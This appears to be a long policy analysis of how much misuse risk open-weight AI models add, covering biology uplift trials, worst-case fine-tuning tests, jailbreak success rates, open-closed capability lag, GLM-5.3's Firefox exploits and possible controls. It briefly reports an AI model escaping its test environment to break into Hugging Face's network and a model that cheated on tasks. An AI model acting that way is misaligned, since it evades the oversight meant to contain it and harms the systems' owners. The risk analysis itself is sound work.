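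Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran such a trial in a real laboratory. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 76 could use only the internet and 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The assessors didn't know which group each sample came from.

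The main measure was whether people completed three tasks that stand in for the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four people with models (5.2 percent) completed all three, compared with five people without models (6.6 percent). The difference was not statistically significant.

That result leaves open whether models made a difference. The 95 percent confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models could have cut the success rate by three-quarters or more than doubled it. So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Experts and skilled forecasters had expected 12 percent of the internet group and 27 percent of the model group to succeed. A trial would need roughly 320 people in each group,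 about four times as many as this one had, for an 80 percent chance of detecting an increase from 6.6 to 13.2 percent.

Other results suggest a modest benefit. In the cell-growing task, 69 percent of the model group succeeded, compared with 55 percent of the internet group, and the model group succeeded about six days sooner. The model group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues pooled the evidence from all the tasks and estimated that models raise the success rate on a typical task by a factor of about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

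The participants' records help explain why the benefit wasn't larger. Models often suggested wrong DNA sequences and materials, and beginners may not have known enough to notice. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model, perhaps because a video can show how to handle equipment. People who used the models more were no more likely to succeed at growing cells.

The trial used closed models with the developers' safety filters switched off, so its results roughly indicate what a beginner might gain from an unrestricted open-weight model of similar ability. They are a poor guide to phishing or online fraud, which require no laboratory skills.

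The trial also doesn't show how much models help experts. Hong and colleagues suggest that trained biologists may get much more from the same model because they can spot a wrong answer and ask more precise questions. But experts can already do routine tasks without help, so their uplift would probably appear in harder work that few of them could complete alone. Testing that would require different tasks as well as different participants.

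Later models could also help beginners more, because models have become much more capable since the trial ended in August 2025. A more accurate model could raise the success rate considerably if wrong sequences were the main obstacle, but it might change little if the obstacle was handling cells and equipment. The trial supplied the laboratory and the materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain.

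### Worst-case testing before a release

The trial measured what beginners achieved. Before releasing an open-weight model, a developer also needs to know what a skilled attacker could get from it. Worst-case testing assumes that the attacker has already removed the model's refusals and trained it further for harmful work.

In August 2025, before releasing its gpt-oss models, OpenAI trained gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*). For biology, the researchers gave it web browsing and tasks related to creating biological threats. For hacking, they used practice challenges that involve breaking into a system to find a hidden piece of text.

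OpenAI tested whether this training could bring the larger model to "High", the level at which its internal rules treat a capability as seriously dangerous. The company's safety advisory group concluded that it could not. The altered model scored below o3, a closed OpenAI model that was itself below High.

OpenAI also compared gpt-oss with other open-weight models to see whether releasing it would give attackers anything new. On most of the biology tests, at least one existing open-weight model scored about as well or better. Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss might slightly increase the biological capabilities available in open models, and these findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to release it.

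This was a much harder test than asking an unmodified model harmful questions. OpenAI had the expertise and computing power to train gpt-oss more effectively than most attackers could. But it was testing its own product, and it used computer-based tests instead of a trial with people. The trial by Hong and colleagues suggests that scores on such tests can overstate what a beginner would achieve in a laboratory. The scores could also understate what an expert might achieve with the model and better tools.

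Comparing each release with existing open models can also miss a gradual rise in capability. If each new release were only 5 percent more capable than the best open model before it, every release would look like a marginal step, yet ten in a row would raise the level by 63 percent. A developer can avoid this problem by also testing against a fixed danger level, as OpenAI did.

The 2025 findings apply only to gpt-oss and to the training methods of the time, and anyone can still download those weights and apply newer methods. More capable open-weight models have appeared since, and each needs its own worst-case test. CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.2 about three weeks after Z.AI released the weights, and tested the model only with its refusals intact.

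## How much of the harm is due to openness

Worst-case tests don't show how much harm a release adds, because some attackers would have found another way to do the same thing. Marginal risk is the harm that occurs with the open model available minus the harm that would have occurred without it. Estimating it requires working out what attackers would have done without the model, which is much harder to observe than what they did.

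### Where the idea comes from

In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) made marginal risk central to the debate. This is the risk that open models add to the risk from closed models and from older technology such as search engines. They found that most studies of misuse had not made that comparison. They thought the marginal risk was low for automated searches for software flaws, partly because defenders could use the same tools, but considerable for sexual images of real people made without their consent.

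In July 2024 the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration, which advises the president on technology policy, concluded that the evidence did not justify restricting open-weight models at the time. It recommended that the government keep collecting evidence and prepare to act, possibly with restrictions, if the risks grew.

Open models can now do hacking work that the models of 2024 could not, so the low estimate for software flaws is out of date. But closed models have also improved, and criminals now trade stolen access to them. Attackers without an open model would therefore also be better equipped than in 2024, so a more capable open model doesn't necessarily mean a higher marginal risk.

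The answer also depends on how many models the comparison removes. If three open models are equally useful to attackers, removing one might prevent no attacks, because its users would switch to the other two. In that case, each model has a marginal risk of zero, even if removing all three would prevent hundreds of attacks. A developer deciding whether to publish one more model needs to know the effect of that model alone, while a government considering a rule for all open-weight models needs to know the effect of removing them all.

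### An example with invented numbers

Suppose 1,000 attackers each carry out one attack using an open-weight model. Without that model, 800 of them would have used resold access to a closed model or older hacking tools, and 200 would have given up. The marginal effect of the open model is therefore 200 attacks, although all 1,000 used it.

The share of attackers who would have found another way is the substitution rate:

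*marginal attacks = attacks using the open model × (1 − substitution rate)*

| Substitution rate | Attacks that would have happened anyway | Marginal attacks |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 1,000 |
| 50% | 500 | 500 |
| 80% | 800 | 200 |
| 90% | 900 | 100 |
| 99% | 990 | 10 |

The result is very sensitive to the rate when the rate is high. Raising it from 80 to 90 percent halves the number of marginal attacks, and raising it from 80 to 99 percent cuts the number by 95 percent. Nobody appears to have measured the rate, so people who agree on how many attacks used open models can still disagree widely about how many of those attacks openness caused.

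Counting only the attacks that would not have happened without the open model can also understate the harm it adds, because the other attackers may have done less damage with a substitute. Suppose 1,000 attacks with the model have ten victims each, for a total of 10,000. If 800 of those attacks would have happened anyway, but with only six victims each, the total without the model would be 4,800. The model then accounts for 5,200 victims, more than half of the total, although only a fifth of the attacks depended on it.

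Researchers could study substitution by tracking the market for stolen keys. If attackers replace stolen access with open models, sales or prices should fall after a strong open model is released. This method would miss attackers who never bought stolen access.

### What attackers would use instead

Closed models are one alternative to open ones, but their developers have also reported serious misuse, including the espionage campaign in which Claude carried out most of the operation. Safeguards on some closed models are also easy to get around. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, the nonprofit Far.ai found hundreds of universal jailbreaks (general-purpose ways around a model's refusals) in xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.

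Attackers who lost access to open models would find closed ones a poor substitute. SaferAI, a safety nonprofit, found that GLM-5.2 refused none of its hacking tasks, whereas Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI couldn't finish the test. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 percent of the time but failed against Claude. They work for Anthropic, which sells Claude, but SaferAI's result is consistent with theirs.

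A developer can also withdraw a closed model that attackers might otherwise use instead of an open one. In June 2026, Amazon told White House officials about a jailbreak in Anthropic's Fable model, and the government responded with export controls that covered all foreign nationals. Anthropic then withdrew both Fable and its more restricted model, Mythos, according to the Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power*. This response was unusually drastic and also cut off lawful users. But an attacker's access to a closed model may last only weeks, whereas a downloaded copy keeps working. The marginal harm of an open model can therefore build up over years, until better models replace it or defences catch up.

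Criminals can also buy malicious models, jailbreak prompts and stolen keys from each other. In Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat*, ransomware analyst Roye Bass says attackers already do this, and that GLM-5.2 lets them build their own versions instead. These attackers already had a substitute, so for them the open model mainly saves money and trouble.

Those savings can still increase the number of attacks. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026 by the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), compares the cost of a long simulated attack at advertised prices. One attempt cost about $85 with Claude Opus, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. A budget of $1,000 would therefore pay for 11 attempts with Claude or 840 with DeepSeek, although DeepSeek's attempts didn't get as far. Price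 matters most to attackers who would otherwise pay for access, because someone using a stolen key pays nothing.

Many attackers may not need a model at all. Sanabria (2026), in *There's now a Cyber Weapon Index*, saw no increase in attacks on flaws unknown to the software's maker, and guessed that attackers were still getting enough out of old, well-known flaws. Another analyst told Axios that many of the malicious programs AI has written for real attacks "just aren't that good". If so, a large share of opportunistic hackers might switch to other methods if they had no access to open models.

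Saxe, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, is more worried about open models. One of Saxe's examples is a long confidence scam that an altered open-weight model runs with little human supervision. A closed model would be a worse substitute here, because the provider would have weeks of messages to notice the fraud. The same is true of sexual material about children, since a closed provider may report the user to the authorities. The substitution rate is probably lowest among people who use open models mainly because nobody can see what they ask.

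### How far open models lag behind closed ones

An open model adds less to what attackers can do if they can already use a closed model of similar ability. If the closed model has strong safeguards, though, an open model that matches it may be the first model of that ability that many attackers can use freely. The open–closed lag is the time it takes for an open model to match a closed one.

AISI estimated that open models lag closed ones in hacking ability by 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025. It tested the models on 70 short tasks, from ones a data analyst might manage to ones that usually require over ten years' experience. GLM-5.2 matched closed models that were four months older. CAISI likewise found GLM-5.2 similar to Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February.

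AISI also had the models attack a simulated company network, a 32-step task that it estimates would take an expert 20 hours. GLM-5.2 did about as well as a closed model almost seven months older. AISI gives this result less weight because it has fewer such networks than short tasks. No one was defending the networks, so success there doesn't mean a model could break into a well-protected company.

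The range of 4 to 7 months applies only to the best open model. On the simulated network, DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than a closed model that was seven months older and not among the best at hacking.

Tests of newer models don't show the lag steadily shrinking. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, reached step 17 on average on the same simulated network, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry used a combined index of hacking tests and found that GLM-5.3 matched the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports Lyptus Research's estimate of a 5.7-month lag.

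The lag between open and closed models is shorter for general ability. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) found that Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model on 3 December 2026, matched a score that a closed model had reached 93 days earlier.

| Source | Open-weight model | What the test measured | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Short hacking tasks | 4 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Attack on a simulated network | Almost 7 months |
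| Barry | GLM-5.3 | Combined index of hacking tests | 6 to 7 months |
| The Decoder | Open models generally | Length of hacking tasks | 5.7 months |
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General ability | 93 days |

These figures depend partly on when and how researchers measure. Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November. The gap then grew by a day each day because no better open model appeared. *How far behind are open models?* also notes that the first model to pass a threshold often does so partly by luck. Researchers usually test more closed models than open ones, so closed models get more chances to pass early, which may make the lag look longer than it is.

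### What the lag buys defenders

When open models lag behind closed ones, defenders have time to use a closed model before attackers can download a similar one. Anthropic tried to use this lag in April 2026 by giving selected defenders access to Mythos Preview, an early version of Mythos. Fasano and colleagues report that these defenders found more than 10,000 flaws in important software. Less than five months after the defenders got access, Z.AI published GLM-5.3, which Anthropic considers similarly able to build complete attacks.

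Finding a flaw protects users only after the software's maker fixes it and they install the fix. Suppose a company completes this process seven months after a closed model appears. If open models lag closed ones by eight months, the midpoint of AISI's 2025 range, the company finishes a month before a comparable open model appears. If the lag is five and a half months, the midpoint of the 2026 range, the company is exposed for six weeks.

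The lag helps only if defenders have access to the closed model and act on what they find. Attackers with a stolen key or a working jailbreak can also use the closed model in the meantime. In June, two months before GLM-5.3's weights came out, the American, British, Canadian, Australian and New Zealand cyber agencies issued a joint warning. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, concluded from it that the agencies no longer believed such abilities could be limited to well-meaning users.

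### GLM-5.3 as a natural experiment

Z.AI announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 but held back the weights for two weeks. According to KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026), the company said that the model had become better at finding security flaws than planned and that it wanted to strengthen the safeguards. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* adds that Z.AI had deliberately trained the model to find flaws. A researcher at the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI, quoted in *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026), knew of no earlier case of a Chinese lab publicly delaying the release of weights for safety reasons.

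The delay gave selected security partners a short head start but could do little to make the published weights safer. Z.AI had added filters for risky requests, monitoring, and training to refuse malicious tasks, but only the training is part of the weights, and users can remove it. The training also seems to have had little effect. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the security company Irregular asked the released model to carry out 13 simulated attacks. GLM-5.3 refused none of them and completed three, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model.

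The weights came out on 28 August. A release on a known date can serve as a natural experiment, in which researchers compare what happened before and after a change they didn't control. If strong open models add a lot of harm, attacks should increase after that date by more than they would have without the release.

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, the podcast host Rob Wiblin said it would be "an actual disaster" if criminals or hostile states got hold of it. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, thought such warnings were exaggerated, but in *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering* he still considered the hacking risk "more nuanced" than earlier scares about open models.

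More than a month after GLM-5.3's weights came out, Lambert wrote that there was "little public evidence that much has changed". Lambert also argued that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos itself had become open-weight in April. In Lambert's view, this would have caused more incidents by accelerating existing trends, but not a sudden jump in risk.

On 30 October, after the rush of announcements about software flaws, Lambert largely stood by this argument but was "nervous" about it and no longer sure that "fine" was the right word. Lambert now expected an expensive change in how the software industry works, and gave more credit to people who had predicted a period of instability but not catastrophe.

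No disaster followed the release in the first month, which is evidence against the most extreme predictions. It is much weaker evidence against smaller effects, because attackers need time to build a new model into their tools, victims may not notice a break-in for weeks, and investigators often can't tell which model an attacker used. Lambert's "acceleration" would also be marginal harm, and it could be substantial.

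### What Epoch AI's test adds

Epoch AI tested what GLM-5.3 could do for an attacker with little skill. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) gave the model security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet delivered to users. GLM-5.3 worked out what the fixes were for and combined several flaws into a complete attack. It succeeded against all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October, for about $1,000 per version.

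Epoch AI spent more than $100,000 on the Firefox work, including preliminary tests and building a safe place to run them. The $1,000 figure is the cost of one more attack after the setup is complete, though a criminal might not need to repeat all the preparation. Epoch AI spent a similar total on Google's Chrome browser without success. Ament and colleagues say this isn't strong evidence that Chrome is safe, because better instructions or a stronger open model might succeed.

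The test is good evidence that GLM-5.3 could help attackers with work that used to take considerable time and expertise, or special access to leading closed models. It doesn't measure marginal risk, because Epoch AI didn't test what the same attacker could have done with a stolen key or another open model. Ament and colleagues also don't say whether open models help attackers more than defenders overall.

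Openness may not have been necessary for these attacks. Epoch AI reached the model through hosted services, including Z.AI's own, and none refused or intervened. Ament and colleagues had described the work as a security exercise, but otherwise acted as a real attacker would. A closed model with equally weak safeguards would have allowed the same attacks. Openness would matter more if the providers improved their safeguards, because an attacker could then move to a private copy. Running one would take powerful hardware. KIberblick puts the minimum for GLM-5.3 at 217 gigabytes, more than 13 times what OpenAI's smaller open model needs.

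### Why timing can't assign the autumn attacks to GLM-5.3

British officials date the marked rise in AI-assisted attacks to September, just after Z.AI published the weights of GLM-5.3. But any of three other developments around that time could have increased attacks even without that release. The attack software ARTEX had come out in July, and Moonshot had scheduled the release of Kimi K3's weights for the end of that month. Software makers were also announcing record numbers of flaws, many of which defenders had found with closed models.

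DeepSeek's models were more common than GLM-5.3 on attackers' ARTEX installations, so GLM-5.3 is not the obvious model to suspect. Even if an investigator found GLM-5.3 on an attacker's server, that would not show whether the attacker could have managed with something else.

Comparing targets would be more informative than a date. Epoch AI's attacks worked on Firefox but not on Chrome, so a rise caused by GLM-5.3 should affect Firefox users more. In a hypothetical case where attacks through unfinished updates rose by 60 percent for Firefox and 50 percent for Chrome, the general trend could explain most of the Firefox increase. The remaining 10 percentage points or so could be due to GLM-5.3 or something else that affected only Firefox. No public data make this comparison possible.

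### Open models in defence

Estimates of marginal risk also have to subtract the harm that open models prevent. If defenders use a model to stop more harm than attackers cause with it, its marginal risk is negative.

In the best-known example, an OpenAI model escaped its test environment and broke into Hugging Face's live network, an incident that Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) dates to no later than July 2026. When Hugging Face investigated, guardrails on leading American models blocked its requests, according to Axios, so the company used GLM-5.2, an open model. An investigator's questions about an attack can closely resemble an attacker's, so safeguards that fail to distinguish them will sometimes block the victim. *When guardrails go wrong* treats the case as clear evidence that open models make cyber defence easier.

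Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, went further and argued that the systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI called this overstated, saying that attackers adapt faster than defenders, since a ransomware group can change its tactics in a week and a hospital needs longer to adapt.

Papadatos is right that Hugging Face is an unusual victim. Its AI specialists could set up GLM-5.2 during an emergency, which few hospitals could do. But hospitals can benefit from other people's defensive work. During its tests, Epoch AI reported a previously unknown flaw to Mozilla, which makes Firefox, and Mozilla fixed it for all users on 27 October. A single repair can protect millions of people, but that is far from showing that defenders gain more than attackers.

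The defensive benefits of open models, like the harms, are hard to attribute to openness because users might have turned to other models instead. Hugging Face might have used another open model, or obtained a closed one through a programme for trusted defenders. Z.AI claims that its models have found more than 2,400 flaws, over 1,000 of them serious, but defenders with closed models might have found many of the same ones. Open models probably make the most difference to defenders who can't get special access to closed models or can't send confidential data to an outside company.

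The benefit also depends on how quickly fixes reach users. Firefox and Chrome now release updates every week, but GLM-5.3 took less than two days to build each of its Firefox attacks. An attacker who starts when a fix becomes public could be ready several days before users receive it.

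## From evidence of misuse to tighter controls

Governments are choosing controls for AI models without a reliable estimate of how much harm open models add. The argument for tighter controls has four premises:

1. Serious misuse occurs and is growing.
2. Open or lightly controlled models add to it.
3. A given control would reduce it.
4. The reduction is worth what the control costs.

The first premise has good support, although nobody has measured how quickly misuse is growing. The second is plausible, but nobody has measured how much open models add. Someone who accepts both could still reject a particular control because it misses most of the misuse or does more harm than good.

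### How much a control can prevent

The effect of a control depends on how much of the misuse it reaches and how many people get around it:

*harm prevented = H × r × (1 − b)*

Here *H* is the yearly harm from open and lightly controlled models, *r* is the share of that harm the control reaches, and *b* is the share of the reached harm that continues because people get around the control. Suppose there are 1,000 attacks a year, a rule for hosting companies reaches 40 percent of them, and 70 percent of the attackers it reaches switch to a private copy. The rule then prevents 120 attacks.

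The fourth premise is a comparison of those 120 attacks with what lawful users lose. Tse and colleagues describe the main benefits at stake: outside researchers with the weights can check a developer's claims, organisations can keep sensitive data in-house, and programmers can adapt a model to a language that large companies neglect. Open models also give customers an alternative to a few dominant suppliers. A control that leaves these benefits intact can be worthwhile even if it prevents little harm.

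### Safety tests before release

A safety test happens before the developer releases the weights, so it can affect every later copy, including those on private computers. But it prevents harm only if a bad result leads someone to change or withhold the model, and it comes too late for models already public.

Testing an intact model's refusals is of little use here, because users can remove the refusals. In Tech Against Terrorism's tests, for example, Llama 3.1 8B scored well until someone removed its safeguards.

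Adam Hadley, who directs Tech Against Terrorism, wants developers to try removing their own models' safeguards before release and to publish the results. He knows of no major open-weight release that came with such a test. But OpenAI's worst-case tests of gpt-oss come close.

The acceptable level of capability may also be lower for an open model. A closed service can use filters and monitoring to reduce the risk from a capable model, but these protections mostly disappear once the weights are public. Tse and colleagues therefore recommend that developers planning an open release set more cautious triggers for extra scrutiny.

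The framework applies only to open models near the frontier, to avoid burdening smaller projects. This leaves out many of the small models that people most often strip of safeguards. A small model may be good enough for harassment, simple fraud or sexual stories about children.

Voluntary tests are also useful only if the developer is willing to act on the results. Z.AI noticed before release that GLM-5.3 was better at finding security flaws than planned, but still published the weights two weeks later.

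### Delayed and staged release

In a staged release, the developer first offers the model through its own service or to selected partners, and publishes the weights later. Casper and colleagues see this as a chance to notice unexpected uses and change the safeguards or the release plan before the weights are published. After publication, the developer has no control over downloaded copies.

A short delay does little to help defenders. If finding a flaw, fixing it and getting the fix to users takes seven months, a two-week delay covers about one-fifteenth of that time. A delay of several months would help more, but hospitals and researchers who need a private copy would also have to wait.

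The developer also learns little from the first stage if nobody monitors how customers use the model. Epoch AI built its Firefox attacks with GLM-5.3 through hosted services, including Z.AI's own, and none of the services intervened.

### Filtering the training data

Developers can filter dangerous material out of a model's training data. This could reduce misuse even when the model runs on a private laptop, because it is harder for a user to add knowledge the model never learned than to remove its refusals.

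The evidence on filtering training data is mixed. Casper and colleagues cite studies in which filtering significantly reduced what models knew about biological threats, but OpenAI found one version of it ineffective for gpt-oss. Casper and colleagues conclude that filtering works better for whole fields of science than for niche topics or general tendencies such as toxic language.

Hacking is a harder case, because repairing a security flaw takes much of the same knowledge as exploiting it. Fraud is harder still, because any model that can write a good business email can also write a phishing email. Filtering is therefore most promising for biological weapons, although the evidence that models help beginners there is still weak. It is least promising for crimes like fraud, which have the most known victims.

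One filtering method described by Casper and colleagues took less than 1 percent of the computing power used to train the model, though it also discarded many harmless documents. Someone with the model's weights can still train it on the missing material. Casper and colleagues accept that enough training can undo any safeguard, so the realistic aim is to make this slow and expensive.

### Removal by hosting platforms

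Platforms such as Hugging Face can delete uncensored models or restrict who downloads them. This affects people who would have found the model there, but not those who already have it or can get it elsewhere.

Deleting an original leaves its copies available, because other accounts have usually published their own versions. Suppose a platform finds and deletes each version of a model with probability *q*, and the model has *k* versions in all. If the platform is equally likely to find each one, the chance that at least one survives is

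*1 − qᵏ*

If *q* is 90 percent, a model with an original and three copies has about a 34 percent chance of remaining available. With nine copies, the chance is about 65 percent. Even a perfect search of one platform would miss versions on other platforms, where Lin and colleagues found a third of the uncensored models they counted. Deletion would work better if it also covered the few accounts that make most of the copies, at least until other accounts replaced them.

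Copies of the attack software ARTEX kept spreading after the original code disappeared from GitHub. Software is smaller and easier to copy than a large model, but an 8-billion-parameter model is also small enough to share.

Removal can still put off casual users, but changing what people see first might achieve more than deleting thousands of pages. Many of the applications that 10a Labs examined use the uncensored models that a popular registry offers by default. If the registry offered an ordinary model instead, programmers who had never sought an uncensored one would probably use it. People who wanted an uncensored model, including security researchers with lawful reasons, could still look for one.

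### Duties on hosts and passwords on servers

Companies that run models for customers could be legally required to monitor for serious misuse, check who their larger customers are and close abusive accounts. Hadley proposes proportionate checks on customers who run models stripped of their safeguards at scale. This requirement would cover lightly controlled deployments, including companion services and resellers, but not models run on private computers.

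Several documented cases involved models hosted by companies that could have intervened. LAMEHUG sent its requests through Hugging Face's service, and companion services ran the chatbots in the Massachusetts stalking case and the Muah.AI leak. Such cases may be overrepresented because hosted services leave records that investigators can find, but they show that controls on hosted services would reach some real misuse.

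Controls on hosts would probably have the most effect on the largest models. Few people own a computer that can run a model as large as GLM-5.3, so many users depend on a host. Tse and colleagues expect misuse of the largest open models to come mainly from well-resourced groups, since running and retraining them takes a lot of computing power and expertise. But a criminal group with enough money could still buy the hardware or use a host in a country with weak rules.

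Monitoring also reduces privacy. A host that reads a hospital's requests may see confidential records, and a host that relies on an automatic classifier will flag many innocent customers. If the duty applied only to companies that sell access to models, it would leave out cloud companies that only rent out machines, and therefore many self-hosted deployments.

Requiring a password on self-hosted servers would impose a much smaller burden. It would stop most strangers from using exposed servers without restricting what the owners do. The software's developers could make it refuse outside connections until the owner sets a password, though existing servers would remain open until their owners installed the update.

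The benefit would probably be small. Few exposed servers answered researchers' test questions, and honeypots have recorded no confirmed harm to other people. An intruder who loses access to an exposed server can use a stolen key instead. But lawful users would lose almost nothing, and owners would stop losing computing power to intruders, so the fourth premise is easy to defend here.

| Control | What it reaches | What it misses |
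|---|---|---|
| Safety tests before release | All later copies, if a bad result changes the release | Models already public; developers who don't test or ignore the results |
| Delayed or staged release | Hosted use before publication | All downloaded copies after publication |
| Filtering of training data | All copies, including private ones | Skills with lawful uses, such as programming; users who retrain the model |
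| Removal by hosting platforms | New downloads from that platform | Existing copies and other platforms |
| Duties on hosts | Hosted open-weight models, companion services, resellers | Private computers; hosts in other countries |
| Passwords on servers | Strangers using exposed servers | The owner's own misuse; private computers; stolen keys |

None of these controls can do much about a capable model that a criminal has already downloaded. Tests and filtering have the widest reach, but they apply only to future models.

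### Who should decide what gets published

Hadley does not want to end open release and considers open models among the most valuable developments in the field, partly because they let countries without a leading AI company run capable systems under their own laws. Hadley's long-term answer is to build refusals so deeply into a model that removing them would ruin its abilities, which no open-weight developer has convincingly done. Hadley thinks that, until one does, a highly capable model with removable safeguards may justify a controlled release or none at all.

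This position is more restrictive than it first appears, because if users can strip the safeguards from every open model, the decision to publish one depends entirely on the chosen capability limit.

Anthropic's chief executive faces the same difficulty. In *Our position on open-weights models*, Amodei (2026) writes that the company has never advocated a ban and calls open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". But *Anthropic Never Advocated For Ban on Open-Weights Models* (2026) reports that he also wants mandatory safety tests for all models, open and closed, before release. In *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, Masnick (2026) objects that Anthropic's conditions would ban everything that makes open models good, and points out that the company has released no open-weight models itself.

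Masnick's objection is stronger against some tests than others. A closed developer can pass a test by adding filters and monitoring, but these do little for a model that anyone can download. A test that failed every model with removable safeguards would therefore ban open models in practice, while a test that failed only models that were dangerously capable without their safeguards would not. By OpenAI's own assessment, gpt-oss would have failed the first test and passed the second.

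In *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, Casper, Kamachee, Weinstock and colleagues (2026) study how mistakes by developers, distributors and governments could contribute to the first major cyber, biological or chemical terrorist attack that depends on AI. Their approach assigns responsibility across the whole life of a model, not only to the decision to publish its weights.

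They end with nine falsifiable predictions about such an attack and two hypothetical scenarios. Falsifiable predictions would improve the debate over whether the world would be "fine" after a release, since almost any outcome could be called "fine". But predictions about the first attack can't be checked until it happens, and one attack may not resemble the next. The scenarios are evidence of what could happen, but not of how likely it is.

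Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who wrote a program that removes models' safeguards, opposes restrictions on principle. Weidmann told NPR that AI is a tool like a search engine and that a very small group of companies now decides what is acceptable. Weidmann argues that if only the powerful have unrestricted models, this "will lock in power structure forever". Weidmann is also working to keep the program available in case platforms take down the models it produces.

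The worry about power is reasonable, and Tse and colleagues count the spread of power among the benefits of openness. That worry is a stronger argument against letting a few companies own all the capable models than against every control. A password requirement doesn't give OpenAI or Google more influence, and a competitor can run a test too. The comparison with a search engine is also weaker now that models can carry out parts of a break-in as well as explain how one works. Unrestricted models don't spread power evenly either, because the strongest ones need hardware that most people can't afford.

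*Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes "selective openness", a middle course between opening all models and opening none, and recommends measures for several groups of stakeholders. It argues that choices made today should not rule out safe openness later, when models may be more capable and harder to govern. Someone would still have to decide which models to open and to whom, and Weidmann worries about that power.

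### Rules that don't bind foreign developers

A common objection to national rules is that many leading open models, including some that attackers favour, come from China. An American law that stopped American companies from publishing weights would not affect the supply of these models, and might lead more people to use them.

A country can partly control the use of models developed abroad. It can regulate hosts and platforms within its borders, whatever the origin of the models they offer, and set conditions for selling to its residents. The EU's AI Act, for example, covers any developer that places a model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. A developer that wants European customers has a reason to comply, but if it withdraws instead, people in the EU may still be able to download the weights.

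Governments can also restrict the chips that developers need. In November 2026 the US government issued rules limiting remote access to advanced American chips and servers, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). Such rules could slow the training of future models, but they can't change existing ones. They are also an imprecise way to reduce misuse, because they would affect both closed and open models.

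*Reported US push to ban Chinese AI models reflects anxiety* (Zhang, 2026), a state newspaper article, quotes Chinese experts who say that American restrictions won't halt China's progress. They have an obvious interest in saying so, but their view doesn't imply that Chinese developers will ignore safety. The Chinese developer Z.AI helped write the framework by Tse and colleagues, which treats open release as irreversible. Shared standards could therefore reach developers that American law can't, though a voluntary framework won't stop a company that sees an advantage in publishing first.

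*Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models* (Uko, 2026) reports that an outright American ban on using Chinese models could be almost impossible to enforce because their weights can be downloaded. Law-abiding businesses would be the most likely to obey it. A ransomware group already breaks more serious laws, so it would have little reason to give up DeepSeek.

### How the evidence reached lawmakers

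In late April 2026, members of the US House of Representatives attended a demonstration of models with their safeguards removed. It was hosted by NCITE, a counterterrorism research consortium at the University of Nebraska at Omaha that receives support from the Department of Homeland Security. According to Michigan Public, Representative Andy Ogles, a Tennessee Republican, called it "frightening" how readily available the software was "on kind of the black market" and said people could use it to build weapons of mass destruction.

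The demonstration was good evidence that the models are easy to obtain and will answer dangerous requests. Many are on ordinary public websites, which makes them even easier to obtain than Ogles suggested. But the answers may be wrong, and a demonstration can't show that anyone could build a weapon from them. Samuel Hunter, NCITE's director of academic research, raised a different concern, that some altered models respond with cheerful encouragement when a user proposes a bombing. For an isolated person, the encouragement might matter more than the instructions, though a demonstration doesn't measure that effect either.

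President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 focused on hacking. It told agencies to adopt by 1 August a voluntary framework for reviewing models before release, and to develop classified tests of models' hacking abilities. The test results would determine which models the government treats as "covered frontier models". Developers can decline a voluntary review, and a hacking test gives little indication of whether a model will help someone plan a bombing.

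In July, just after Moonshot introduced Kimi K3, the debate turned to China. Officials were looking for ways to discourage American companies from using Chinese models. *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026) reports that the options included limits on government purchasing and warnings about cybersecurity. The year before, the Commerce Department had considered adding Chinese AI laboratories to its Entity List, which would have required Americans to get a licence to access their technology.

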